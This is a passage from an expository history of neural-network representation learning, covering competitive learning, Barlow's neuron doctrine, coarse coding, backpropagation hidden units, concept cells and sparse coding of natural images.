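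The mathematics explains both the neat halves and the variation. An arrangement is most stable when the winner's input exceeds the other units' inputs by the widest average margin. For dipoles, this means minimizing the sum of B/N over all the units, where N is the number of dipoles a unit wins and B is the number of times one of those dipoles overlaps a dipole won by another unit. Short borders reduce B. Equal shares also help. With two units and 24 dipoles, the sum is B/6 if each unit wins 12, but 2B/9 if one wins 6 and the other 18. A horizontal cut through the middle is exactly as good as a vertical one, so a unit's meaning can be partly an accident of training, even when the division is sensible.

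In a cluster of four units, three took over compact squares of the grid, but the fourth responded to two separate areas, even after 4,000 presentations. Today it would be called a polysemantic unit. Unlike the letters combined by Fukushima's mixed units, the two areas had no parts in common. Rumelhart and Zipser showed that this arrangement was not quite the best one available, but was stable enough to last.

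Another series of experiments used letters drawn on a grid of 7 by 14 points, with room for two letters side by side. When Rumelhart and Zipser presented the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB to a cluster of two units, the units became letter detectors. In some runs one unit responded to A and the other to B in the first position, and in other runs they divided the pairs by the second letter. When a cluster had four units, each unit came to detect one of the four pairs, making it a word detector.

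They then added pairs so that the first letter could be A or B and the second A, B, C or D. A cluster of two now always detected the first letter, and a cluster of four always detected the second. The number of units, which the researchers chose in advance, determined which level of structure the cluster found. When they presented single letters to two units, the units detected parts of letters. One responded to A and E, which looked alike in the typeface, and the other to B and S.

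Rumelhart and Zipser could override the resemblance between letters by adding a second letter. They trained a cluster of two units on the pairs AA, BA, SB and EB, in which A always followed A or B, and B always followed S or E. The units divided the pairs by the second letter. When the researchers then showed the first letter alone, one unit responded to A and B and the other to S and E, a grouping they called "unnatural". The network had no teacher in the usual sense, but the researchers could decide what it learned by choosing which letters occurred together. A cluster's categories therefore reflect the statistics of its training data, which may not match the similarities a person would notice.

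Rumelhart and Zipser presented the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6 by 6 grid, hoping that a cluster of two units would separate them by orientation. Instead, each unit came to respond to three horizontal lines and three vertical ones. Parallel lines share no points, while a horizontal line and a vertical one always cross at one point. Since the learning rule measures similarity only by overlap, it treats a line as more similar to the lines that cross it than to those parallel to it.

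Rumelhart and Zipser tried to correct this by adding a second grid beside the first. One fixed line appeared on it with every horizontal pattern, and another with every vertical pattern. Two units learned to tell these extra lines apart but learned nothing useful about the original grid. Each point in the original grid was on for one of the six vertical lines and one of the six horizontal lines, so all the weights from that grid became equal. When they removed the extra lines, the units responded at random.

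A cluster of four units did better. Two units divided the vertical lines between them, three each, and the other two divided the horizontal lines, and they continued to do this without the extra lines. The researchers then trained two such clusters and fed their outputs to a final cluster of two units. A vertical line always activated a "vertical" unit in both middle clusters, and a horizontal line always activated a "horizontal" unit in both. These pairs of active units were like dipoles that fell into two separate groups, and the final cluster learned to distinguish horizontal from vertical. A single layer of threshold units cannot make this distinction, so the experiment showed that competitive learning could build useful intermediate features, though only after the researchers had arranged the training data to produce them.

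### Units that never win

The letters covered only part of their grid, so some input lines were never active. A unit that happened to start with most of its weight on those lines would lose every competition, and because the rule updates only the winners, it would never improve. On the sphere, such a unit lies far from all the patterns, and another unit is always closer. Researchers now call it a *dead unit*, and the same problem later appeared in sparse autoencoders.

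Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies for units that keep losing. In *leaky learning*, the losers also move toward the input, at about a tenth of the winner's rate. Distant units slowly drift into the region where the patterns lie and begin to win some of them. The other remedy gives each unit an adjustable threshold, which falls when the unit loses and rises when it wins, so a unit that keeps losing becomes increasingly sensitive. They compared this threshold with a mechanism that Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro had published in 1982. Both remedies worked about equally well in the experiments, though Rumelhart and Zipser warned that the thresholds were harder to analyse and might distort the competition.

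DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), found fault with leaky learning. If every unit moves a little toward every input, all the units shift toward the overall average, and training takes longer. DeSieno developed the idea of adjustable thresholds instead. The method keeps a running estimate p_i of how often each unit wins, and calculates a bias from it:

b_i = C(1/N − p_i)

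N is the number of units and C sets the strength of the effect. The network subtracts the bias from the squared distance between the unit's weights and the input, and the unit with the smallest result learns. With 15 units, each should win about 6.7 per cent of the time. If C is 10, the value DeSieno used, a unit that has won 20 per cent of the time has a bias of −1.33, and a unit that has never won has a bias of 0.67. When the inputs and weights all lie between 0 and 1, no squared distance can exceed 1, so the unit that has never won will beat the overused one whatever the input. The bias affects only which unit learns, and the network's output still comes from the unit whose weights are closest to the input.

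DeSieno tested the conscience on random numbers between 0 and 1 that were concentrated near zero. Fifteen units, all starting at 0.5, had spread out correctly after 3,200 presentations with the conscience, but still had not after 32,000 without it. DeSieno then removed all inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. Without the conscience, a single unit crossed the gap and won every input on the far side, while the others stayed behind. With it, the units spread over both sides.

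DeSieno wanted the units to win equally often because a code with one active unit carries the most information when every unit is equally likely to be active. Fifteen equally likely units carry about 3.9 bits per input, while a layer in which the same unit always wins carries none. This is a good reason to balance the units when the aim is to transmit data, but a weaker one when each unit should represent a property of the world, because some properties are much rarer than others.

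### Competing again on what is left

Rumelhart and Zipser had left another problem open. Two clusters with the same inputs may discover the same division, in which case the second adds nothing. They mentioned in a footnote that clusters could be made to repel one another, but they did not pursue the idea. Mozer, in *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (1990), solved the problem by subtraction. The first cluster chooses the unit whose weights are closest to the input. The network subtracts those weights from the input and passes the remainder to a second cluster, which does the same:

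x^(s+1) = x^(s) − w_win^(s)

Here x^(s) is the input to stage *s*, and w_win^(s) is the weight vector of the unit that wins there. Each stage removes what it has captured, so the next captures something else. The sum of the winners' weight vectors approximates the original input. This is the dictionary equation x ≈ Dz from the first section, where D contains the weight vectors and z has a single 1 for each stage and zeros elsewhere.

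Mozer illustrated the method with four inputs at the corners of a rectangle: (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). The first stage has two units, which learn the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0) because the rectangle is wider than it is high. Subtracting the winner's weights leaves (0, −0.5) or (0, 0.5), which the two units of the second stage learn. The input (1, 0.5) is therefore coded as "right, upper". Two clusters working independently might both have learned to distinguish left from right.

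A single cluster would need one unit for each corner, and none of its units would stand for "right" or "upper" alone. The rectangle needs four units either way, but to distinguish every combination of ten independent yes-or-no properties, a single cluster needs 1,024 units, while ten stages of two need only 20. The pairs also preserve similarity, since two inputs on the right side share a unit. With two units per stage, half of all the units are active for every input, so this code was distributed but not sparse. Larger clusters at each stage would have made it sparse.

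Mozer also had to prevent dead units, and added a term to the learning rule that makes the units in a cluster win equally often:

Δw_i = γ(x − w_i)(1 − βȳ_i)

Here β is the number of units in the cluster, ȳ_i is the fraction of inputs for which unit *i* wins, and γ is a step size. In a cluster of two, the last factor for a unit that wins 90 per cent of the time is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which pushes the unit away from the inputs. The other unit's factor is 0.8, which pulls it toward them. Mozer reduced γ to zero over roughly the first 5,000 presentations so that this pressure would not affect the final result. Mozer considered the term more principled than leaky learning, but did not cite DeSieno's conscience mechanism, which served the same purpose.

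The main test was image compression. Mozer trained a network of 80 stages, with two units each, on 125,000 random patches of 8 by 8 pixels from a single picture of 600 by 460 pixels. Recording which unit wins takes one bit per stage, so the network describes the 64 pixels of a patch in 80 bits, or 1.25 bits per pixel, compared with 8 in the original picture.

Cottrell, Munro and Zipser had compressed the same picture in 1989 with an autoencoder, a network trained by backpropagation to reproduce its input through a smaller middle layer. The table compares the two methods by signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in which higher is better.

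| Bits per pixel | Stages used | Mozer | Cottrell, Munro and Zipser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80 | 2.366 | 2.324 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.270 | 2.170 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 2.146 | 1.746 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1.975 | not available |

Mozer's advantage was slight at 1.25 bits per pixel and much larger at 0.75. The autoencoder's middle units had graded activations, which Cottrell and colleagues rounded only after training. Nothing in the training ensured that the rounded values would keep the important information. Mozer's network used all-or-nothing choices from the start. However, the test used only one picture, the same one Mozer had trained the network on.

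Mozer obtained all four results from a single training run. Each stage learns from what the earlier stages leave over, so its weights do not depend on how many stages follow. To compress the picture further, Mozer dropped the later stages and kept, for example, the first 32. The early stages capture the largest variations in the picture and the later ones add progressively finer corrections, so quality falls gradually as the code gets shorter.

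Mozer then discovered, "much to my dismay", that the method was virtually identical to one engineers already used. In vector quantization, a sender and a receiver hold the same list of standard vectors, and the sender transmits only the number of the vector closest to the data. In the multistep version, which Robert Gray had described in 1984, the sender then codes the remaining error with a second list, and so on. DeSieno had already linked competitive learning to the basic method, describing it as a form of vector quantization. De Sa and Ballard, in *A Note on Learning Vector Quantization*, later recommended competitive learning for unlabelled data because it minimizes the reconstruction error.

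Ambros-Ingerson, Granger and Lynch published a variant in 1990 that grew out of a model of an evolutionarily old part of the cortex. It also subtracted the winning unit's weights from the input and ran the competition again, but it chose the unit with the largest total input, while Mozer's method chose the unit whose weights were closest to the input pattern. Mozer objected that their rule made it hard to say what the network was computing, or whether anyone could reconstruct the input from its code. In 1993, signal-processing researchers introduced matching pursuit, which also subtracts one dictionary element at a time but lets the amount of each vary.

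Mozer still saw some value in the neural-network version as a source of extensions that the engineers did not seem to have tried. One, which Mozer had not yet tested, was to rotate or stretch the remainder between stages so that patterns differing only in orientation could share the same later units.

The episode is an early case of rediscovery, recorded only because Mozer chose to mention it. The published paper cites Gray, so anyone reading only the reference list would conclude that Mozer got the method from Gray.

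## Barlow's neuron doctrine and distributed representations

The Neocognitron's final layer had one unit per digit, while Mozer's network spread each patch of a picture over many units. Both results followed largely from how the networks were designed, so neither shows whether one unit can stand for one concept in a brain or in a large trained network. By 1986 researchers disagreed openly about this. The physiologist Horace Barlow had done the most to make the case for single units, and he had started by asking how the nervous system could represent sensory information economically.

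### Saving impulses

Messages from the sense organs pass through several relays on their way to the cortex. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays recode the messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy has an exact definition here:

redundancy = 1 − H/(CT)

H is the average information in a message, T is the average duration of a message, and C is the most information per second that the nerve fibres could carry. Barlow took the number of fibres as given, so a relay could reduce redundancy only by sending fewer impulses. It should use few impulses for common messages and keep the patterns with many impulses for rare ones.

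Barlow worked this out for a relay with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose that in 100 moments neither input fires 88 times, both fire 9 times, A fires alone twice and B fires alone once. The relay sends no impulses for the most common case, X alone when both inputs fire, Y alone when only A fires, and both X and Y for the rarest case, when only B fires. This reduces the total from 21 impulses to 13 without losing information. X fires exactly when B does, and Y fires when exactly one of the inputs does. Using fewer impulses has therefore produced a unit, Y, that represents a relation between the inputs and can't be described by its response to either one separately.

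The cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, and spreading a message over more cells reduces the number of impulses further. Barlow speculated that at the highest level very few cells, perhaps only one, might be active at any instant. He offered this "for entertainment only", but defended it by comparing it with writing. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is at most 53 bits a second. A million cells, firing one at a time and producing ten impulses a second in total, could carry about 200 bits a second, although each cell would fire only about once a day. An animal could then learn to respond to an event by linking the response to a single cell.

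### Cardinals and grandmothers

In 1972 Barlow turned these ideas into a "neuron doctrine" for perception. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces its five "dogmas". First, Barlow held that to understand the nervous system, one should study how individual cells interact. Second, the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Third, experience and development together match each neuron's *trigger feature*, the pattern that makes it fire, to redundant patterns in the input. Fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Fifth, when a neuron fires fast, its trigger feature is very likely to be present. In the dictionary equation x ≈ Dz, by contrast, a high activation in z means that x contains a large amount of the corresponding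 direction in D.

The neuroscientist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors the cells' activity, but objected that the doctrine did not explain what the system is computing.

People often confuse Barlow's proposal with the grandmother cell. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces that name to a story Jerome Lettvin told MIT students around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon removes some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother. Afterwards the patient remembers food she cooked but not who cooked it. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons.

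The theory allowed many cells per grandmother, as the 18,000 cells suggest, but required them all to respond to the same thing, so that any one of them would be enough to represent her. Barlow thought such cells inadequate because a percept has many aspects at once. He proposed a small number of "cardinal" cells instead. The name plays on the "pontifical" cell to which William James had imagined consciousness might be attached, since cardinals are more numerous than popes and rank below them. Each cardinal cell contributes something different, as words do in a sentence, so a few cells together might represent a grandmother, her hat and her expression.

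Barlow was writing about brains, but his doctrine also implies a simple procedure for studying an artificial network. One can examine the units one at a time to find out what makes each respond, and expect to describe it in about a word or a phrase.

### Coarse coding

Geoffrey Hinton and the editors, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, made the opposing case in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which also includes the chapter on competitive learning. They granted that one unit per item is the easiest scheme to understand, but argued that it uses units inefficiently. Their central example was *coarse coding*, in which each unit responds to a wide range of inputs and the ranges overlap.

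Suppose 100 units encode the position of a dot on a square ten centimetres wide. In a local code, each unit covers its own square centimetre, so a dot that moves straight across produces ten different codes. Suppose instead that each unit covers a circle with a radius of two centimetres, and the centres are scattered at random. The dot enters every circle whose centre lies within two centimetres of its path. Ignoring the edges, these centres fill a strip of ten by four centimetres, which contains about 40 of them. The code changes when the dot enters a circle and again when it leaves, so the same path produces about 80 codes. The layer as a whole therefore locates the dot about eight times more accurately, even though each unit responds to a larger area.

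For a property with k dimensions, coded by n units whose ranges have radius r, the general result is

accuracy ∝ n r^(k−1)

The position of a dot has two dimensions, so doubling the radius doubles the accuracy. The edge of an object in space may have six, for its position, orientation and length, and doubling the radius then multiplies the accuracy by 32. In the example above, only 12 or 13 units are active for any one dot, so the code is fairly sparse. The disagreement was about what each active unit means, since Barlow had little reason to object to how many were active.

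Coarse coding becomes less useful when several items are present. Two dots one centimetre apart fall mostly into the same circles, and the layer cannot distinguish many arrangements of nearby dots. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the circles should be about as wide as the distance between dots. By that rule, with circles four centimetres wide, the square has room for about six dots, whereas the local code could show a dot in each of its 100 cells.

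A code can also fail to record which properties belong together, which is called the *binding problem*. If one group of units gives the horizontal position and another the vertical, dots at (2, 3) and (7, 8) activate the same four units as dots at (2, 8) and (7, 3). Two remedies are to have units for combinations of properties, or to keep a separate group of units for each role, so that in "chimpanzees like onions" the chimpanzees and the onions are represented by different groups. The chapter noted that coarse codes tend to get coarser as they act on one another, and that lateral inhibition was probably necessary to prevent this.

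### What shared units buy

The chimpanzee example also shows the main benefit of overlap, which is that learning about one ape carries over to others. Suppose each ape is a pattern of four active units, two that all apes share and two of its own. The network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adding 1 to the weight from each of their active units to a "likes onions" unit. The input to that unit is now 4 for chimpanzees and 2 for gorillas, even though the network has learned nothing about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons do not like onions, by subtracting 1 from each of their four weights, the shared weights return to zero. The input falls to 0 for gorillas and 2 for chimpanzees, so the network now treats the taste for onions as specific to chimpanzees. With one unit per species, a separate process would have to transfer knowledge from one ape to another.

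Arbitrary associations, such as those between spellings and meanings, seem to need a unit for each word, because similar spellings can have unrelated meanings. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart showed that they do not. In their scheme, each middle unit responds to a whole set of words and supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. An element comes on only if all the active middle units support it. The chance that a wrong element comes on is

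f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

where p is the proportion of words whose meaning contains the element, w is the number of words per unit, and u is the number of units active for each word. With 40 words per unit and ten active units per word, the layer handles four times as many words as it has units. If each element occurs in one per cent of words, f is about 0.000013. If it occurs in ten per cent, f is 0.85 and the scheme is useless. The distributed code works only because the elements of meaning are themselves rare, a condition that returned in the 2022 account of superposition.

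They also trained a network with 20 middle units to link 20 three-letter strings to random meanings, and it was eventually correct 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one middle unit usually made several words slightly less reliable and did not erase any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of a different word. This resembles a disorder in which patients shown the word "peach" may say "apricot".

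Lettvin's surgeon would have found no unit devoted to a single word to remove from this network, because each unit took part in representing many words. An analyst would have to look at patterns across the layer, rather than at individual units, to learn which word was present.

### Hidden units shaped by the task

These arguments did not explain how a network should choose its patterns. What a network learns about chimpanzees can generalize to gorillas only if the patterns for the two animals share units. Competitive learning was one way to find such units. Backpropagation was another, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in a later chapter of the same book.

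Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, set out the procedure. It first measures the error E, half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. It then calculates how E would change if each unit in a middle, or *hidden*, layer became more active:

∂E/∂y_i = Σ_j w_ji ∂E/∂x_j

Here y_i is the activation of hidden unit *i*, x_j is the total input to output unit *j*, and w_ji is the weight between them. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 2 to an output that should rise, where ∂E/∂x is −0.1, and a weight of −1 to an output that should fall, where ∂E/∂x is 0.05. The sum is −0.2 − 0.05 = −0.25. It is negative, so increasing the hidden unit's activation would reduce the error, and the procedure changes the unit's incoming weights to make it more active for this input. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives the correction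 for every weight.

Plaut and Hinton tested this on artificial sound patterns with six frequencies and nine moments. The network had to classify tones in heavy noise as either rising at the beginning or staying level. After 250,000 examples it was right 97.8 per cent of the time, which was probably close to the best possible. Most of its 24 hidden units were off for any one example. Each unit covered several combinations of pitch and starting time, and several units covered each combination. Plaut and Hinton called the result an "ecology", in which every unit fills a niche left by the others.

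Fukushima had needed competition to stop neighbouring units from learning the same thing, but this backpropagation network had no connections within a layer. Its units started with different small random weights and stayed different because a second copy of an existing detector would do little to reduce the remaining error. In principle, backpropagation could also learn to separate horizontal and vertical lines using only labels, without the extra lines that Rumelhart and Zipser had added. It could learn many other tasks in the same way, and over the following years it largely displaced self-organized learning as the usual way to train hidden layers.

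The change also affected what a hidden unit was likely to represent. A competitive unit's weights show its typical input, but backpropagation adjusts a unit's weights in whatever way reduces the output error, given what all the other units are doing. The task alone did not favor units that were easy to interpret, but Plaut and Hinton made theirs easier to read by letting every weight decay slightly, so that useless weights shrank toward zero.

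Some hidden units were readable anyway. In 1986 Hinton trained a network on the relationships in two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to output the right relative. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people, so it contained no information about what they had in common. Yet among the six hidden units that recoded the person, one came to distinguish the English from the Italians, another represented the generation, and another the branch of the family. Others had no obvious meaning. Barez and colleagues count this network among the early work on what neural networks learn. The result gave some support to both sides. Each person was represented by a pattern over shared units, as Hinton expected, but several of those units had a meaning that could be stated in a phrase,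 as Barlow would have hoped.

Paul Smolensky, another contributor to the 1986 volumes, argued in 1988 that single units lie below the level of concepts. In this account, a concept is a pattern over many units, and a single unit need not correspond to anything people have a word for. In one example, Smolensky subtracts the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee. The result represents coffee, but only as it appears in a cup, with properties such as being a hot liquid. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee would give a different result. On this view, an analyst should look for concepts in the relations between whole patterns and expect them to vary with context.

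Jeffrey Elman developed methods that suited this expectation. He trained networks to predict the next word in simple sentences, where the text supplies the right answers. In 1990 he averaged the hidden patterns for each word, grouped similar averages together, and found that nouns had separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. Barez and colleagues note that in 1991 he used principal component analysis to follow the hidden layer through a sentence. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. One component separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones.

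Neither method needs any single unit to be meaningful. But principal components cannot serve as an overcomplete dictionary, because they must all be at right angles to each other and a layer cannot have more of them than it has units.

### The localist reply

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers still defended selective units in a 2009 *Psychological Review* article, which the science writer Zimmer (2009) described as a call to take Lettvin's surgeon seriously. Gross and colleagues had found cells in monkeys that responded to faces, but even the most selective cells usually responded more weakly to several other faces too. Gross took this as a sign that groups of cells represent a face together. Bowers replied that a localist theory also predicts weaker responses to similar things. For example, in a network with one unit per word, the unit for "dog" also receives some input from "dot".

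Another argument for selective units is that they avoid the confusion that overlapping patterns cause, which matters if a network often has to represent several things at once. Hinton and his co-authors had admitted this weakness of distributed representations. In 2014 Bowers and colleagues trained a network to hold several words in memory together and found that it developed units for single letters and words. It developed more of these units when it had to hold more words. Backpropagation can therefore produce local codes when they help with the task, so the kind of code depends on the task as well as the learning rule.

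Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, doubted that local and distributed codes were alternatives. A network with one unit for each letter, for example, uses a local code when shown one letter and a distributed code when shown two, although nothing in the network has changed. They criticized competitive networks that fix the number of winners in advance, because such networks cannot represent one letter and two letters equally well.

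The most striking evidence for selective cells came from people with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes let Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues record from single neurons while the patients looked at pictures. In 2005 they reported a cell that fired for seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 other pictures. Another responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Researchers later called these *concept cells*.

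The discoverers hesitated to call them grandmother cells. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* explains that there must be more than one Aniston cell, because nobody would have found a single one among the perhaps a billion cells in that part of the brain. Similar reasoning suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing. In a typical experiment, about 15 of 100 recorded cells responded to at least one of about 100 pictures. If a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and each cell responds to exactly one of them, only about one of the 100 cells should have responded. To get 15, each cell would have to respond to about 16 of the 10,000. Researchers usually showed patients familiar things, which may have raised the number of responses, but they also observed individual cells responding to more than one thing. The next day, the Aniston cell also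 fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A cell that fired for Luke Skywalker also fired for Yoda. These cells could be said to stand for broader concepts, such as the cast of a programme, but almost any set of related responses could be described that way.

Brain damage provides weaker evidence. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) found no reported cases of patients losing the ability to recognize a single, highly familiar object, and presented this as evidence against grandmother cells. But if thousands of cells represent each object and are scattered among the cells for other objects, no ordinary injury would destroy only the cells for one object.

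Recordings also tend to miss the most selective cells. Földiák pointed out that a cell tuned to a single object stays quiet for everything else, so researchers with limited time move on to another. When they do find a cell that responds to one picture, they cannot show that it would ignore all the pictures they never tried. An analyst can test a unit in an artificial network on millions of inputs, which reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

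## Sparse coding of natural images, 1987–1997

Barlow had expected a few cells to be active for each thing an animal perceives, but the competitive networks of the 1980s mostly allowed only one active unit per cluster. In 1990 Peter Földiák, who had written a paper with Barlow the year before, described a single layer in which any number of units could be active at once, though usually only a few were. Földiák drew on both lines of work, citing several of Barlow's papers as well as Rumelhart and Zipser, Grossberg, Kohonen and von der Malsburg.

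### Three local rules

The inputs x_j and outputs y_i of Földiák's network are all 0 or 1. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold t_i, and receives inhibition from the other output units through weights w_ij. After each input, three rules change the network:

Δq_ij = β y_i (x_j − q_ij)

Δw_ij = −α (y_i y_j − p²)

Δt_i = γ (y_i − p)

Here q_ij is the weight from input *j* to unit *i*, and α, β and γ are learning rates. The researcher chooses p, the fraction of inputs for which each unit should be active.

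The first rule is Hebbian and resembles Rumelhart and Zipser's, except that every active unit learns. As in theirs, each weight approaches the probability that its input is on when the unit is active.

The second rule sets the inhibition between units, which was fixed in the Cognitron. If two units were independent and each was active for a tenth of the inputs (p = 0.1), they would be active together for one input in 100 (p²). If they are instead active together for five in 100, the connection between them changes by −0.04α on average, so they inhibit each other more strongly until they are active together only as often as they would be by chance. The rule is called "anti-Hebbian" because joint activity makes the connection more negative.

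The third rule raises a unit's threshold when the unit is active too often and lowers it when the unit is active too rarely. It serves the same purpose as DeSieno's conscience mechanism.

Each rule uses only quantities available at the connection or unit it changes, which makes the network more plausible as a model of the brain. None of the rules measures how well the outputs describe the input.

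*自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (伊達, 2005), a Japanese lecture note on Földiák's paper, describes the paper's two experiments in detail. In the first, each picture had 8 by 8 points, and each of eight horizontal and eight vertical bars appeared independently with a probability of 1/8. A picture therefore contained two bars on average, and about six pictures in ten contained at least two. A cluster with a single winner would need 65,536 units to tell apart every possible combination of bars. Földiák's network had 16 output units, which learned to detect single bars during 1,200 presentations.

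This arrangement is stable when p is 1/8. A unit that detects one bar is active for 1/8 of the pictures, so its threshold stays the same on average. Two such units are active together for 1/64 of the pictures, which is p², so the inhibition between them stays the same too. The input weights settle at 1 for the eight points of the bar and about 0.23 everywhere else, because other bars sometimes cover those points. If p were 1/4, a unit would have to respond to roughly two bars to be active that often, so the researcher's choice of p partly determines how many bars each unit represents.

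In the second experiment, Földiák presented printed characters from a Sun-3 workstation as often as they occurred in an English text. The table compares the characters with the code the network had developed after 16,000 presentations.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Binary units | 120 | 16 |
| Distinct patterns | 82 | 48 |
| Information per character, in bits | 4.34 | 4.22 |
| Sum of the information in each unit taken separately, in bits | 24.14 | 5.86 |
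| Redundancy | 4.56 | 0.39 |

Redundancy here is the excess of the fourth row over the third, divided by the third. It would be zero if the units were independent. The code removed most of the redundancy and lost only 0.12 bits of information per character, even though some characters became indistinguishable. For example, the letters k, B, R and F all activated the same two units. The network must have confused mostly rare characters, since it lost so little information. Each character activated between zero and four units, and the most common characters activated the fewest, much as Barlow had proposed in 1961.

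Bars and printed letters are artificial, and the bars really were independent parts. Whether natural scenes also have independent parts was a question about the images as much as about the networks.

### What natural images have in common

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond to a small region of the visual field, a particular orientation and a limited range of spatial frequencies (the number of light and dark stripes that fit into a given distance). In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, David Field (1987) asked whether such cells were well suited to the scenes that animals see. He photographed six scenes in England and Greece that contained no roads, buildings or other artificial objects, and analysed the images at 256 by 256 pixels.

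Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. In all six pictures, the amplitude of these waves fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency halved the amplitude and quartered the power. But a band from 2f to 4f contains four times as many waves as a band from f to 2f, once all orientations are counted, so each octave, or doubling of frequency, contained about the same total power. A viewer who walks toward such a scene finds the same mixture of coarse and fine detail at every distance. Field noted exceptions, such as grass or the night sky.

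Field then compared codes that each described a picture with about as many filters as it had pixels. The filters resembled simple cells, and their bandwidth, the range of frequencies to which each filter responds, varied from code to code. The narrower a filter's bandwidth, the larger the area it must cover. For each bandwidth, Field measured how much of the picture's total variance came from the most active 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the filters.

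Two artificial pictures showed that neither a code with one unit per pixel nor a code with one unit per wave is efficient for all images. The first consisted of scattered dots covering 1 per cent of the pixels, so the pixel code needed only 1 per cent of its units, while the wave code needed nearly all of its units. The second was a sum of ten waves, which the wave code described with ten numbers out of a possible 65,536, while the pixel code needed a large share of its units.

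The natural scenes fell in between. With one possible exception among the six, their variance was concentrated in the fewest filters when the filters had bandwidths of 0.5 to 1.5 octaves, close to the range found in simple cells. Field thought this supported Barlow's view that vision reduces redundancy, but warned that six pictures were too few to prove anything.

In 1994 Field used a larger sample and drew a sharper distinction. A *compact* code, as Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, defined it, describes the input with as few units as possible for a given error. A *sparse distributed* code keeps all its units and uses each of them equally often across many pictures, but only a few for any one picture. Field proposed to measure this by the kurtosis of each unit's activations u:

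K = ⟨(u − ū)⁴⟩ / ⟨(u − ū)²⟩² − 3

The brackets denote averages and ū is the mean. Kurtosis is zero for the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution and high for a unit that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A unit that is always either +1 or −1, equally often, has a kurtosis of −2. If the unit is instead 0 for 90 per cent of inputs and +1 or −1, equally often, for the rest, its kurtosis is 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7. In 55 natural scenes, kurtosis was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the visual cortex.

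### Why principal components miss edges

At the time, researchers usually learned codes from images with principal component analysis, which gives the best compact code and which several Hebbian networks performed. Graham uses a figure from Field's 1994 paper to explain that principal component analysis fails to find sparse structure even in two dimensions.

Suppose every input is a positive or negative multiple of one of two patterns, (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6). The first coordinate varies more than the second, and the two are uncorrelated because the patterns' contributions to the correlation cancel. The principal components are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither component matches a pattern, and describing each input takes both components. A dictionary made of the two original patterns would describe each input with a single nonzero coefficient. Principal component analysis cannot find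 this dictionary because its components must be at right angles, which the patterns are not, and because it uses only variances and pairwise correlations.

The second limitation is more serious for pictures. Each wave in a picture has an amplitude and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. At an edge, waves of many frequencies line up so that they all change from dark to light at the same place. Correlations between pairs of pixels depend only on the amplitudes, so they don't capture this alignment. Yet viewers recognize a picture mostly from its phases. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, point out that a picture without its phase information looks like noise, while one with its amplitudes evened out is still recognizable.

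Bruno Olshausen and Field, who worked together at Cornell University, demonstrated the point with a picture of squiggly lines. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), they measured how often each combination of values occurred in every pair of points up to eight pixels apart. They then flipped points in another picture until it had nearly the same statistics, but the result contained no lines. When they matched the statistics of three-by-three blocks of points instead, the lines reappeared.

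They also calculated the principal components of natural images directly. The components were waves extending across the whole patch, and most did not resemble anything physiologists had found in the cortex. The first few seemed oriented, but images with natural amplitudes and random phases, which contain no edges, gave components that looked identical.

### Solving for the code and learning the dictionary

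Field had chosen the filters in advance and measured how sparse their responses were. The next step was to require sparseness and let the filters change. In their 1996 *Nature* paper, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, stated the aim as a single cost to minimize. In the notation used earlier, where x is a patch of a picture, D the dictionary and z the code, it is

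E = |x − Dz|² + λ Σ_i S(z_i/σ)

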